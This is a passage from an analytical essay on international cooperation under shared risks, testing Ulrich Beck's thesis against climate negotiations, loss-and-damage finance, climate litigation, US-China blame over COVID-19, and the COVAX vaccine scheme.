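The old dispute over liability continues in the fund's meetings. Palmuu (2026) reports in *Loss & Damage Fund* that in July developed countries opposed a text "urging" new contributions and preferred "encouraging" them. To some governments, "urging" implies that they owe the money. The developed countries lost that argument but blocked a pledging event planned for 2026. Palmuu writes for the Third World Network, which campaigns for developing countries, but the board does seem to have spent a good deal of time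 on the choice of verb.

The fund has attracted less in three years than donors gave the ozone treaty's fund for 2024–2026. Self-interest can explain the difference. Paying a factory in another country to stop using CFCs protects the donor's own population from ultraviolet light, but paying to rebuild a bridge in Nepal does not reduce warming in the donor's country. Beck and Levy's realism, in which governments help others to secure themselves, gives little reason to expect payments for loss and damage. Only a sense of obligation would give donors a reason to make them, and donors have been careful not to admit to one.

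### The court's opinion and the fossil-fuel companies

At the request of Vanuatu and its allies, the UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice what international law requires of states on climate change. In July 2025, the court unanimously found that governments' pledges under the Paris Agreement must reflect their highest possible ambition. It also found that customary law requires states to prevent significant harm to the climate, even if they are outside the climate treaties. A state that breaches its obligations may have to pay compensation if the injured state can show a sufficiently direct and certain causal link between the breach and the harm.

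The court considered the problem that Beck called organised irresponsibility. It held that an injured state can invoke the responsibility of each state that contributed to the harm by breaching its obligations, even if many others contributed too. Licensing or subsidising fossil fuels can count as a breach. But the advisory opinion is not binding, and a country seeking compensation would still need evidence about its particular loss and a court with jurisdiction over the accused state. The opinion strengthens developing countries' argument in negotiations but has not yet brought them any money.

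Companies face the same question in national courts. In 2014, the geographer Richard Heede traced 63 per cent of industrial carbon dioxide and methane emissions since 1751 to 90 producers of fossil fuels and cement. Christopher Callahan and Justin Mankin (2025) estimated the economic damage from extreme heat attributable to individual producers, which came to trillions of dollars for the largest. A producer can correctly answer that its customers burned the fuel and that governments encouraged them to. But Exxon's internal research predicted global warming quite accurately from the late 1970s, while the company publicly cast doubt on the science for years.

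Courts have begun to accept that companies can be held responsible for their emissions, though they have rejected the specific claims in two prominent cases. Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a Peruvian farmer, sued the German energy company RWE for about 0.5 per cent of the cost of protecting his town from a glacial lake, to match the company's share of historical emissions. In May 2025, a German appeal court dismissed his case because the flood risk to his house was too small, but said that a large emitter could in principle be liable for harm abroad. A Dutch appeal court held in 2024 that Shell has a duty to limit its emissions, but overturned an order to cut them by 45 per cent. These cases do little for cooperation between states, but they make it harder for a company to argue that it can't be held responsible because everyone contributes to climate change.

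### Would people pay?

Governments often claim that voters would not accept the cost of deeper cuts. Peter Andre and colleagues tested this claim in *Globally representative evidence on the actual and perceived support for climate action* (2024), using a Gallup survey of almost 130,000 people in 125 countries. Sixty-nine per cent of respondents said they would give 1 per cent of their household income every month to fight global warming, and another 6 per cent said they would give a smaller amount. Eighty-nine per cent wanted their government to do more.

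The survey also asked respondents what share of their fellow citizens would give 1 per cent. The average guess was 43 per cent, well below the true figure, and people underestimated one another in every country. Those who expected more from others were also more willing to give. Many players in the laboratory games behaved the same way, so correcting the underestimate might increase support for climate policy.

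Respondents who said yes did not have to pay anything, however. In 2021 Swiss voters narrowly rejected a law that would have raised charges on fuel and flights, and in 2023 they approved a climate law that relied on subsidies instead. Willingness also averaged only 62 per cent in the richest fifth of countries, which emit the most per person, compared with 78 per cent in the poorest fifth. Nor does the survey fully test Beck's claim, because Andre and colleagues asked people about others in their own country. People who trust their compatriots to pay may still expect foreigners to cheat, and the survey did not measure how many do.

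### American withdrawal

The United States has left the Paris Agreement twice. The first withdrawal lasted from November 2020 to February 2021, and the second took effect on 27 January 2026, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *COP30 fortaleceu multilateralismo, diz Corrêa do Lago*. EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026) reports that the country is also due to leave the 1992 convention in 2027. President Trump has called climate change a hoax, so his government does not share the perception of danger that Beck's mechanism depends on. In 2025, it asked UNEP to remove American data from that year's Emissions Gap Report. UNEP's director, Inger Andersen, called this impossible "because it's one planet", according to e-mc2.gr's *New UN Report Warns of Lagging Climate Action*, a repost of an Inside Climate News article.

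No other country has followed the United States out of the Paris Agreement. André Corrêa do Lago, the Brazilian diplomat who presided over COP30, takes this as proof that cooperation has grown stronger, but it is better evidence that membership requires little. Members have weakened their climate policies and remained in good standing. The EU has softened its plan to phase out petrol cars, New Zealand has cut its methane target and Canada has abolished its consumer carbon charge, according to Sada El-Balad's *نيويورك تايمز*, an Egyptian summary of a New York Times report.

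### Belém and Antalya

At COP30 in Belém, Brazil, in November 2025, governments called for tripling adaptation funding by 2035, but more than 80 countries failed to get a plan for moving away from fossil fuels into the final text. The adaptation promise was weak from the start. The UN's Adaptation Fund missed its annual target of $300 million in 2023, 2024 and 2025, according to *Climate Funds Pledge Tracker* (Thwaites, 2026).

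A year later, COP31 in Antalya, Turkey, became the longest COP in history and ended without an overall agreement. Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen* (2026) reports that governments could not agree on the baseline for tripling adaptation money. The final draft did not mention fossil fuels, although all governments had agreed in Dubai in 2023 to transition away from them. The EU, Panama and the Marshall Islands were among those that rejected the draft.

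The explanations for the failure resemble those after Copenhagen, though the main countries involved are different. Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, blame the EU for threatening to walk out, and say that many developing countries would have accepted the text despite its weakness on finance. Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock* cites sources in the Turkish presidency who said that the EU objected to provisions on trade after Saudi Arabia had accepted a reference to fossil fuels. The EU replied that the final text failed to acknowledge the role of fossil fuels. The New Indian Express's *COP-out* blames rich countries for refusing to make measurable financial commitments, and Saudi Arabia and Russia for opposing stronger language on fossil fuels.

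The last account is the most convincing because it can explain why both halves of the bargain were missing. The EU's refusal did prevent a consensus, but the Marshall Islands, which rising seas may make uninhabitable, had no evident interest in protecting European budgets. The presidency's sources also had a reason to blame others, since the presidency had run the conference that failed.

Governments did agree on 36 other items in Antalya, mostly modest or procedural ones. Outside the negotiations, about 80 countries signed up to a global target of getting 35 per cent of final energy use from electricity by 2035, according to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026). When a text requires consensus, any determined group of countries can block it. Coalitions like this one avoid that problem, but they leave out countries that do not want to join.

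### What the pledges add up to

UNEP concluded in its 2026 report, published shortly before COP31, that the world can no longer avoid a substantial overshoot of 1.5°C, the lower of the two limits in the Paris Agreement. Even in the report's most favourable scenario, warming peaks at 1.7–1.8°C before falling back by 2100.

| Cut in global emissions from the 2025 level | By 2030 | By 2035 |
|---|---|---|
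| Needed for the lowest overshoot of 1.5°C | 18% | 45% |
| If countries fully carry out their latest pledges | 5–8% | 11–15% |

*UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), Desdemona Despair's repost of UNEP's summary, puts the difference in 2035 at 16 billion tonnes, even if countries also carry out the pledges that are conditional on foreign help. That is more than a quarter of current emissions.

The projections have also worsened. In 2025, UNEP expected 2.3–2.5°C of warming if countries carried out their pledges. A year later it expected 2.6°C, partly because UNEP no longer counted the American pledge. The gap between what countries have pledged and what their policies will achieve appears to have narrowed, but mainly because UNEP removed this large pledge, which the United States was not going to keep.

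### Border charges and cheap solar panels

Countries that make deep emissions cuts worry that their factories will lose business to countries that don't. To prevent this, the EU began charging in 2026 for imports of steel, cement, aluminium, fertiliser and a few other goods under its Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism. Suppose a tonne of steel causes 2 tonnes of emissions and European steelmakers pay €75 for each tonne they emit. An importer would owe €150, or €110 if the foreign steelmaker had already paid a carbon price of €20 per tonne of emissions at home. The EU is gradually introducing the charge until 2034 as it withdraws free emission permits from its own producers.

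India, China and many other developing countries call the charge protectionist, and it was among their grievances in Antalya. They have a point, because the EU wrote the rules alone, keeps the revenue and applies the same price to poor and rich countries, which is hard to reconcile with differentiated responsibilities. But the charge also gives foreign governments a reason to tax carbon themselves, since otherwise their exporters pay the EU. Turkey passed a law for a national carbon market in 2025, and China extended its own market to steel, cement and aluminium the same year. Both also had domestic reasons, so it is too early to say how much the charge contributed.

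The ozone treaty also restricted trade, but its members agreed on the restrictions together, and a country could avoid them by joining. An exporter can reduce the European charge by cutting emissions, but it has no vote on the rules.

Rivalry over clean technology has probably reduced emissions more. China subsidised its solar industry to dominate a growing market and now has over 80 per cent of the world's capacity to make panels. Its factories made more than the domestic market could use and sold the rest cheaply abroad. Pakistan imported about 17 gigawatts of panels in 2024, a very large amount relative to its electricity system, though no climate agreement required it to. American and European tariffs on Chinese electric cars, by contrast, protect jobs by making a cleaner product more expensive. Defensive competition can speed up or slow down the response to a common danger, depending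 on whether a government tries to sell more of the remedy or to keep out a rival's version.

### How far the climate case fits Beck's claim

Governments have jointly recognised the danger of climate change for longer than almost any other. They approve the IPCC's summaries line by line, so they cannot easily disown the science. The current American government is the main exception, but emissions also rose under administrations that accepted the science. Failure to recognise the danger therefore explains only part of the weak response, so climate change is the strongest evidence so far against Beck's strong claim.

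Countries on all sides have blamed one another for climate change, and much of that blame has been accurate. It has hindered cooperation mainly where it implied that some countries owed others a debt. Rich countries have been more willing to discuss their future emissions than to accept liability for past ones, and developing countries have hesitated to accept limits on their own emissions while that debt remains unpaid.

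Some of the cooperation has been costly. European countries have paid for emission cuts and climate finance for decades, and the money rich countries provide each year far exceeds anything in the ozone case. But most governments have pledged roughly what they were prepared to do anyway. Public attention has also faded. Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, complained in Antalya that climate change had disappeared from world leaders' speeches. Beck would have expected cooperation to weaken as attention faded, and the weaker policies in Europe, Canada and New Zealand suggest he was right at least about that.

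## COVID-19: the dispute over who was to blame

Governments have weeks to respond to a pandemic, compared with decades for climate change. COVID-19 was first detected in Wuhan, China, in December 2019, and the virus had reached most of the world by mid-March 2020. Neither China nor the United States could keep it out for long. Each had laboratories, factories and data that the other needed, but within three months they were accusing each other of causing the disaster.

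### From thanks to accusations

The Wuhan authorities announced a cluster of pneumonia cases on 31 December. They played down the danger over the next three weeks, and police reprimanded Li Wenliang, an eye doctor who had warned others, for "spreading rumours". He died of COVID-19 in February. A team led by the Shanghai virologist Zhang Yongzhen published the virus's genome on 11 January without official permission, and the authorities closed his laboratory the next day. The government did not publicly acknowledge that the virus was spreading between people until 20 January. It locked down Wuhan three days later.

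President Trump first responded to the outbreak by thanking Xi Jinping on Twitter on 24 January and praising China's transparency. He had signed a trade deal with China nine days earlier and was telling Americans that the virus posed little risk to them. At a special meeting with their Chinese counterpart in February, South-East Asian foreign ministers also commended China for sharing information promptly.

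The tone changed as the epidemic took hold in the United States. On 12 March, Zhao Lijian, a spokesman for the Chinese foreign ministry, suggested that the US Army might have brought the virus to Wuhan. Trump began writing "Chinese Virus" on 16 March and said the next day that he was responding to the claim about the Army, though his secretary of state had already been using "Wuhan virus". On 25 March, the G7 foreign ministers failed to issue a joint statement because the United States insisted on the term "Wuhan virus" and the others refused.

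Trump then accused the World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, of helping China to hide the outbreak, and suspended American payments to it in April. In July he gave the required year's notice of withdrawal, which President Biden cancelled in January 2021.

Beck expected blame to soften as a danger grows. But Trump praised China while he was dismissing the danger and blamed China once he could no longer dismiss it, as research on blame avoidance would lead us to expect. The trade deal also gave him a reason to be polite in January, so the timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that he blamed China to avoid blame himself.

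### What each government had to gain

The American complaint about late reporting was accurate. Christensen (2020) explained in *A Modern Tragedy?*, written that May, why local officials might hide an outbreak. The Chinese system often punishes them for bad outcomes they could not have prevented, and an anti-corruption campaign had made them more afraid of attracting attention. He thought it likely that leaders in Beijing had covered things up too, because the failures reflected badly on one-party rule.

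China also had a legitimate grievance about the disease being named after a place. WHO had advised against such names since 2015 because they stigmatise people from there, and Chinese Americans were reporting more harassment. However, there was no evidence for Zhao's story about the US Army.

Loh and Loke, in *COVID-19 and the International Politics of Blame*, studied how Beijing responded to criticism between late 2019 and mid-2021. Beijing defended itself by presenting China as a victim and using diplomatic meetings to collect praise, including from South-East Asian ministers. It also attacked its critics. The Chinese embassy in Venezuela, a friendly country, told officials who spoke of the "Chinese coronavirus" to put on a mask and shut up. Beijing also sent medical supplies abroad and publicised them widely, which Loh and Loke call "proactive benevolence". Aid can therefore be a form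 of blame management, though it can still help hospitals that are short of masks.

Much of this was meant for Chinese citizens. The Communist Party does not face competitive elections, but it depends on a reputation for competence. It dismissed local officials, which deflected public anger from the national leadership. Twitter is blocked in China, but images of diplomats' combative tweets circulated there as proof that the country was standing up for itself. Loh and Loke conclude that the campaign worked better at home than abroad. They also note that censorship makes it hard to know what people under authoritarian governments believe. In June 2021, Xi told officials to present a more "lovable" China.

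After Australia's government called for an independent inquiry in April 2020, the Chinese ambassador hinted that Chinese consumers might stop buying Australian wine and beef. China imposed duties of about 80 per cent on Australian barley in May and more than 100 per cent on most Australian wine in November. Chinese officials said the duties were a response to Australian exporters selling below cost, but few people believed them because of the timing. China did not lift the last of these duties until 2024.

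Trump was running for re-election in the United States, and Christensen cites leaked Republican guidance that advised Senate candidates to blame China and WHO and to praise the president for limiting travel from China. Biden's campaign replied that Trump had been too soft on China. Biden's supporters also complained that the administration had allowed protective masks to go there, even though sending masks to the centre of an outbreak was a sensible way to slow it.

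WHO was itself open to criticism for waiting until 30 January to declare an international emergency. Christensen suspected that China had pressured WHO or that WHO had trusted too much in what governments told it. But he doubted that the delay explained much of what went wrong in the United States, because the administration kept dismissing the threat for weeks after the declaration.

Rivalry only partly explains the breakdown in cooperation between the United States and China. Christensen points out that the two countries had worked together against Ebola in West Africa in 2014. Relations were better then, but the two governments also didn't have to explain to their own citizens why the epidemic had started or why so many of them were dying.

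Both governments showed signs of shifting blame. Beijing accused the US Army without an inquiry to support the charge, and it silenced people who described its own failures. Trump was right that China reported the outbreak late, but he left out that he had praised its transparency and spent weeks reassuring Americans.

### Did the accusations persuade anyone?

An online experiment tested whether the "Chinese Virus" label reduced blame of the US government. On 25 and 26 March 2020, researchers randomly assigned 1,200 American adults to read about the spread of either "COVID-19" or the "Chinese Virus". Participants then rated how much the federal government was to blame, from 0 to 100. The average rating was about 50 in both groups, and the one-point increase with the "Chinese Virus" label was well within the margin of error. Liberals gave an average rating of 61 and conservatives 30, and the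 label did not significantly change either figure.

The label had been in the news for more than a week, so many participants had already heard it, and the sample had too few conservatives to be representative. Even so, the experiment provides no evidence that the label protected the president. Politicians may accuse foreigners to avoid blame, whether or not it works.

Party loyalty seems to have mattered more. The political scientists Matthew Graham and Shikhar Singh, in *An Outbreak of Selective Attribution*, found that Democrats and Republicans came to disagree about the president's responsibility for the pandemic in its first weeks, even as their perceptions of the danger and their own behaviour changed in similar ways. Graham and Singh attribute the disagreement mainly to people's earlier beliefs about Trump's competence rather than a wish to defend their own side. Under either explanation,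 people can agree that a danger is growing and still disagree about who is responsible.

Lin (2021), in *COVID-19 and American Attitudes toward U.S.-China Disputes*, examined how people who blamed China wanted to respond. Of 1,000 Americans recruited online in May 2020, 855 passed the attention checks. Respondents chose which government they considered responsible for the harm in the United States.

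| Who was responsible | All | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| China alone | 36% | 49% | 25% |
| The United States alone | 28% | 19% | 38% |
| Both | 30% | 25% | 29% |
| Neither | 7% | 8% | 7% |

Lin then asked how the United States should respond to China's territorial claims in the South China Sea, with options ranging from accepting the claims to military confrontation. Among people who blamed China alone, the ratio of those choosing military confrontation to those accepting the claims was 2.6 times as high as among people who blamed both governments. The equivalent ratio for economic sanctions was 2.2 times as high. These figures allow for differences in party, nationalism and general hawkishness. People who blamed China alone also tended to want higher tariffs on Chinese goods, but that link was significant only at the weak 10 per cent level with all the controls included.

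Lin found an association between blame and hawkish views but did not show that blame caused them. People who already distrusted China may have been more likely both to blame it for the virus and to favour sanctions, even if the controls reduce this problem. Blaming China alone was also associated with choosing verbal condemnation over acceptance, by a ratio of 2.3, so part of the result may be unwillingness to concede anything to China.

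Hostility to China was common. Pew Research Center's *Half of Americans think the U.S. should hold China responsible* (2020) found that half of Americans wanted to hold China responsible even if relations got worse.

People in rich countries nevertheless tended to think that cooperation would have helped. The Pew Research Center surveyed 14,276 people in 14 advanced economies that summer. Its report, *International Cooperation Welcomed Across 14 Advanced Economies*, found that a median of 59 per cent thought more cooperation would have reduced cases in their own country, while 36 per cent thought no amount would have. The doubters were a majority in Denmark (78 per cent), Australia (59 per cent) and Germany (56 per cent). All three had come through the first wave fairly well, so their citizens may have seen less to improve. That can't be the whole explanation, because South Korea had also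 done well and most people there thought cooperation would have helped.

This gives Beck's argument some support, but the question did not mention any sacrifice. When Pew asked people whether their country should consider other countries' interests even if that meant compromising, a median of 58 per cent still agreed, but only 41 per cent of Australians and 39 per cent of Japanese did. Americans were again divided by party. Pew found that 68 per cent of Republicans wanted the United States to follow its own interests even when other countries disagreed, compared with 19 per cent of Democrats, counting independents who lean towards each party. An American president who wanted to work with China would probably have faced the most resistance from Republican voters.

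### The penalty for reporting

The first country to report a danger can suffer for it even if nobody blames it. In November 2021, scientists in Botswana and South Africa identified a heavily mutated variant of the virus, later called Omicron, and South Africa announced it on 25 November. Britain suspended flights from six southern African countries within a day. The European Union and the United States soon restricted travel from the region too, although WHO had advised against hasty bans.

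Dutch officials found Omicron in samples taken on 19 and 23 November, before South Africa announced the variant. Omicron was already in Europe, but the travel bans fell on southern Africa, whose scientists had looked for it and reported it. South Africa's foreign ministry said the country was being punished for its ability to detect new variants quickly. Tulio de Oliveira, who led much of the South African work, warned that the loss of flights could leave his laboratories without the chemicals they needed to keep tracking the virus. By the time the United States lifted its ban on 31 December, Omicron was causing most new infections there.

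The governments that imposed the bans had some excuse. They knew little about the variant, and delaying its spread by even a few days might have let them give more people booster doses. But they left southern Africa worse off for sharing information that benefited everyone.

In a simple model, the next government to discover a danger loses *T* from travel bans if it reports the danger. If it stays silent, there is a probability *p* that someone else discovers the danger, and the government then suffers the same bans plus a penalty *S* for concealment. Its average loss from silence is *p*(*T* + *S*), so reporting leaves it better off only if *S* is greater than *T*(1 − *p*)/*p*. If the loss from bans is 10 and the chance of discovery is 50 per cent, the penalty must be more than 10. If the chance of discovery is 80 per cent, a penalty above 2.5 is enough.

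Other countries can therefore encourage reporting by punishing concealment more, by watching more closely, or by making the bans less damaging to the country that reports. Swedish radiation detectors in 1986 and the air monitors that detected the CFC-11 emissions made discovery more likely. Testing waste water and arriving travellers can do the same for viruses. The model leaves out the help that a reporting country may receive and the professional honesty of its scientists, which probably mattered more in South Africa than any calculation.

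The International Health Regulations, a treaty that binds nearly every country, require a government to notify WHO within 24 hours of concluding that an outbreak may be an international emergency. They also prohibit other governments from restricting travel more than the health risk requires. WHO cannot punish violations of either rule. China faced no formal penalty for its delays in 2020, nor did the countries that banned travellers from southern Africa in 2021.

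### What investigators know about the origin

Scientists and intelligence agencies still consider two explanations plausible. The virus may have passed to people from an animal, perhaps one on sale in a Wuhan market, or it may have escaped during research. The Wuhan Institute of Virology studied related bat viruses.

A joint team of international and Chinese experts visited Wuhan in early 2021 and judged a laboratory accident extremely unlikely. WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said the team had not examined that possibility thoroughly enough. When WHO proposed a second phase that included audits of laboratories, China refused. WHO then set up a new panel of 27 experts, which published its conclusions in June 2025.

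WHO (2025) reports that the panel found the available evidence pointed towards an animal source but did not rule out a laboratory leak. China had not supplied hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients, details of the animals sold in Wuhan's markets, or information about the work and safety conditions at its laboratories. According to Health Policy Watch, the panel ruled out imported frozen food as the source, an explanation Chinese officials had promoted, and found little evidence that the virus had been deliberately manipulated.

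China withheld information, and the panel's chair said that Germany and the United States had also failed to provide unpublished material, Terra Daily reports. One panel member resigned that week, and three others asked to have their names removed from the report.

American intelligence agencies remain divided over the origin of COVID-19. Hart's *The Lab-Leak Memos* quotes a memorandum of 17 January 2025 that sets out their positions. Hart's newsletter is partisan, but the quotations match the agencies' public statements.

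| Agency | More likely origin | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| FBI | Research-related incident | Moderate |
| Department of Energy | Research-related incident | Low |
| CIA | Research-related incident | Low |
| Four unnamed agencies and the National Intelligence Council | Contact with an animal | Low, as of 2023 |

In American intelligence reports, "low confidence" means that the information is scant, questionable or fragmentary, so it is a mistake to count the agencies' conclusions like votes. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the Biden administration ordered the CIA's review and that the agency's outgoing director told analysts to reach a more decisive conclusion. The CIA published the result days after President Trump returned to office, under a new director who had long favoured the laboratory explanation. ASCP's *CIA Now Says SARS-CoV-2 Is More Likely To Have Been Leaked*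 (2025), a summary of press reports, cites an NBC source who said the analysts had re-examined existing information and had no new information.

The two governments have since been less cautious than their experts. In April 2025, the White House published a web page presenting a laboratory leak as the true origin of the virus. A Chinese government paper that month suggested that the virus might have emerged in the United States.

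American officials have also blamed one another for the pandemic. In June 2026, the office of Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, published a statement titled *Fauci Funded Wuhan Lab Research That Sparked COVID*. It accused Anthony Fauci, a former head of the government's infectious disease institute, of manipulating intelligence assessments and lying to Congress. Çebi Demir (2026) notes in *US intelligence chief releases declassified COVID-19 records, alleges Fauci misled Congress* that nobody had independently verified the declassified records and that Fauci has repeatedly denied misleading lawmakers. The agencies Gabbard oversaw also still disagreed about the pandemic's origin, which her office's title presents as settled.

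Secrecy remains a problem on the American side. In *Newly released U.S. intelligence memo reveals plans for independent COVID origins study*, the campaign group U.S. Right to Know describes having to sue for the January 2025 memorandum, which included a plan for an outside panel. The intelligence director's office called the June release its final response. In November, however, Kamb (2026) reported in *Former CIA officer challenges secrecy over COVID origins records* that a retired officer thought more of the records could be made public.

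### When blame is accountability

Christensen proposed that the two governments stop criticising each other's early response, work together against the virus, and commit to a later international investigation. One objection is that establishing who was responsible helps prevent the next pandemic. The remedy is stricter control of dangerous research if the virus came from a laboratory, or control of the wildlife trade if it came from a market. A government has less reason to impose either control if it expects never to answer for its conduct.

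The objection is right that finding out what happened matters, and it exposes a weakness in Christensen's plan, which is that evidence disappears. Officials closed and disinfected the main suspected market on 1 January 2020, and the animals once sold there can no longer be tested. The revised account of Chernobyl came six years after the explosion but was still useful because engineers could examine other reactors of the same design. Investigators of an outbreak have no such second chance, so they should start at once, even if governments leave punishment until later.

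The objection is weaker as a defence of what the two governments did. Global Issues' *Four Years Later, Still No Clarity* (2025) quotes Deborah Birx, who coordinated the White House response in 2020, as saying that Chinese openness would have settled where the virus came from. She may be right, but once American officials had announced an origin and talked about making China pay, Chinese officials had more to lose from opening their laboratories. China had concealed information before anyone abroad accused it, but the accusations probably helped prolong the secrecy.

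Governments could also judge how they had handled the virus without knowing where it came from. In May 2020, WHO's members, including China, called for an impartial review of the international response. The resulting independent panel reported a year later that China could have acted faster in January and that WHO could have declared an emergency about a week earlier. It called February 2020 a "lost month", in which many other countries waited to see what would happen. The panel could spread responsibility this widely because it had no voters to satisfy. Unlike the dispute over the name "Wuhan virus", it also produced recommendations that governments could act on.

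### The break with WHO and the state of cooperation

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, Trump again ordered the United States to leave WHO, and the withdrawal took effect on 22 January 2026. In the order, he cited the agency's handling of COVID-19, its failure to reform and the influence of other members, and complained that China paid far less than the United States. His complaint about China is a concern about relative gains, though the two countries' compulsory dues were much closer by then. WHO said the United States left owing about $260 million.

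The remaining members approved a 20 per cent increase in their dues in May 2025, but WHO still cut its planned two-year budget by about a fifth. China promised an extra $500 million over five years. The American withdrawal weakened WHO and may well increase the Chinese influence that Trump had complained about.

The two governments did not both see the virus as a serious threat until March 2020, when it was too late to contain it. Both recognized the danger from then on, so disagreement about it cannot explain why they failed to work together that spring. Each blamed the other, partly with good reason, and leaders in both countries had domestic reasons to continue. This is stronger evidence than the climate case that shared risk leads to blame, because the danger was immediate and neither government could expect the other to remove it alone.

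The most valuable early act of cooperation came from scientists. The genome that Zhang's team released allowed laboratories everywhere to start work on tests and vaccines, and his laboratory was penalized for releasing it. Chinese and American researchers went on publishing together in 2020 while their governments traded accusations. Beck was right in this case that people could become tied to distant others without their governments' approval. But these researchers could not open a market to inspectors or release patient records that the state wanted to withhold.

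Many states protected themselves at others' expense. By April 2020, about 80 countries and customs territories had restricted exports of masks, medicines or other medical goods, according to the World Trade Organization. China used trade to punish Australia for calling for an inquiry into the pandemic's origins. Travel bans later penalized southern African countries after scientists there reported the Omicron variant.

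## COVID-19: vaccines and the Pandemic Agreement

While China and the United States argued about where the virus came from, scientists and governments in many countries worked together on treatments and vaccines. Often the same governments also blocked exports and bought vaccines ahead of others. They shared information far more readily than masks or vaccine doses.

### Genomes, drug trials and masks

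Zhang Yongzhen's team released the virus's genome on 11 January 2020. Within two days, the American company Moderna and US government scientists had used it to settle on a vaccine design, and the first volunteer received a dose on 16 March. Any laboratory could use the sequence without leaving less for the others.

Drug trials had the same advantage. A country that enrolled patients in WHO's Solidarity trial gave up very little and learned what all the others had learned. Early in the pandemic, doctors tried many treatments on groups too small to show whether any worked. Solidarity instead randomly assigned hospital patients in 30 countries to the same few treatments, so researchers could combine the results. By October 2020, with more than 11,000 patients, it had found that four drugs, including hydroxychloroquine and remdesivir, did little or nothing to prevent deaths. Posocco and Watson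 (2023), in *Re-imagining the nation-state*, cite research that credits the trial with cutting the time needed by 80 per cent.

Masks are harder to share, because a country that gives them away has fewer for itself. In March 2020, Italy, the first EU country with a large outbreak, asked other members to give it priority in mask exports. None did, according to Posocco and Watson, and France and Germany temporarily blocked such exports. The European Commission then required official permission for exports from the EU, and the national bans on exports to other members soon ended. Member states were cooperating again, but partly by restricting exports to countries outside the EU. Those countries had to look elsewhere while dozens of other governments were also restricting exports.

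### How COVAX was meant to work

COVAX was a scheme for pooling countries' vaccine purchases. WHO ran it with Gavi, which helps poorer countries pay for vaccines, and CEPI, which funds the development of new ones. UNICEF handled much of the delivery. Richer members would pay for their own doses, and donors would pay for doses for 92 poorer countries. COVAX planned to distribute the doses in proportion to population until each country had enough for 20 per cent of its people, roughly its health workers and those at highest risk.

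The scheme also offered insurance, since nobody knew in 2020 which vaccines would work. If each candidate had a 20 per cent chance of success, independently of the others, a country that ordered from one company would have a 20 per cent chance of getting a working vaccine. A pool that ordered from ten would have a chance of 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 per cent, of getting at least one.

This was a good offer for a country that could afford to order only one vaccine, but rich countries could insure themselves by ordering several. Canada signed contracts with seven companies for up to about 400 million doses, more than ten for each resident. By the same arithmetic, seven orders give a 79 per cent chance that at least one vaccine succeeds, and Canada did not have to share the doses. For a country in that position, COVAX was mainly a reserve supply or a way to give aid.

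The advance purchases brought everyone some benefit by giving companies the money to build production lines before trials had finished, so the world had more doses in 2021 than it would have had otherwise. They became defensive competition once several vaccines had proved effective and rich countries kept their priority access to all of them. High-income countries reserved 83 per cent of the doses from Pfizer and its German partner BioNTech, and 73 per cent of Moderna's, according to *Understanding the challenges to COVID-19 vaccines and treatment options*. Pfizer agreed to sell COVAX 40 million doses and had delivered just over 1 million by mid-May 2021.

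### Why it missed its target

COVAX aimed to distribute 2 billion doses by the end of 2021 but fell behind within weeks. *The Race for Global Equitable Access to COVID-19 Vaccines* provides the figures for March, *Global COVID-19 Vaccine Inequity* provides those for Africa, and *COVAX and COVID‐19 Vaccine Inequity* provides those for the whole year.

| Period | Doses expected from COVAX | Doses delivered |
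|---|---|---|
| Up to the end of March 2021 | 100 million | 38 million |
| First half of 2021, African countries only | 66 million | 18.2 million |
| Up to the end of 2021 | 2 billion | 957 million |

Even the 957 million doses did not all go to poorer countries, because COVAX's contracts reserved a fifth of them for rich ones. By December 2021, people around the world had received 9.72 billion doses. Low-income countries, with about 9 per cent of the world's population, had received 73 million of these, or less than 1 per cent. *COVAX and COVID‐19 Vaccine Inequity* reports that high-income and upper-middle-income countries got 6.25 billion, but this exaggerates how much they took from others, because it includes well over 2 billion doses given in China, an upper-middle-income country, and made mostly there.

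COVAX fell short partly because its money came late. By the end of 2020, it had raised about $2.4 billion for poorer countries, while the United States alone had committed more than $10 billion to vaccine companies. By September 2021, COVAX had raised over $10 billion and signed binding agreements for up to 4.5 billion doses, according to WHO's *Joint COVAX Statement on Supply Forecast for 2021 and early 2022* (2021). But other buyers had earlier claims on the factories' output.

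The other reason is that COVAX depended on one company, the Serum Institute of India, which made AstraZeneca's vaccine under licence. It provided nearly three-quarters of COVAX's initial supply, according to *Outlook of pandemic preparedness in a post-COVID-19 world*. After India halted exports in March 2021, COVAX was soon 90 million doses short. India did not resume shipments to COVAX until November, so the full loss was much larger.

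In the September statement, which UNICEF also published, COVAX's partners blamed early purchases by wealthy countries, export bans, manufacturers' bilateral deals and production problems. Gavi's *COVAX* gives a similar list, including the timing of regulatory approvals. All of this was true, but it covers only other people's failings and omits COVAX's own reliance on one supplier, the Serum Institute. In COVAX's defence, the Serum Institute was the world's largest vaccine maker and charged little, and most other companies had already sold their early doses.

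Scarcity explains less of what happened later. By September 2021, factories were making nearly 1.5 billion doses a month, according to *Towards a new model of global health justice*. WHO had asked rich countries to delay booster doses until the end of the year, but many went ahead. The paper argues that a delay would not have freed enough doses to meet the global targets. Donated vaccines often arrived close to their expiry dates, and some health services could not use them in time. At the end of 2022, only about 22 per cent of people in low-income countries had received a dose. When COVAX closed at the end of 2023, it had delivered almost all of the 2 billion doses it had promised for 2021.

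### India's halt to exports

India's decision to stop exporting vaccines is harder to condemn than the hoarding by rich countries, because few elected governments would have kept exporting in the same situation. By 28 April 2021, India had sent 66.37 million doses abroad. *Addressing Different Needs* lists three routes: COVAX, commercial contracts and Vaccine Maitri, the government's own programme to supply friendly countries. Only about 20 million doses went to COVAX. India was then reporting well over 300,000 new cases a day, hospitals were running out of oxygen, and about 2 per cent of Indians had received two doses.

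American policy had also made production in India harder. The United States gave its own vaccine makers first claim on supplies such as filters and the bags used to grow cells. In April, the head of the Serum Institute publicly appealed to President Biden to allow exports of raw materials. One country's defensive measure thus reduced supplies in another, which then had more reason to keep its own products at home.

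### The EU and AstraZeneca

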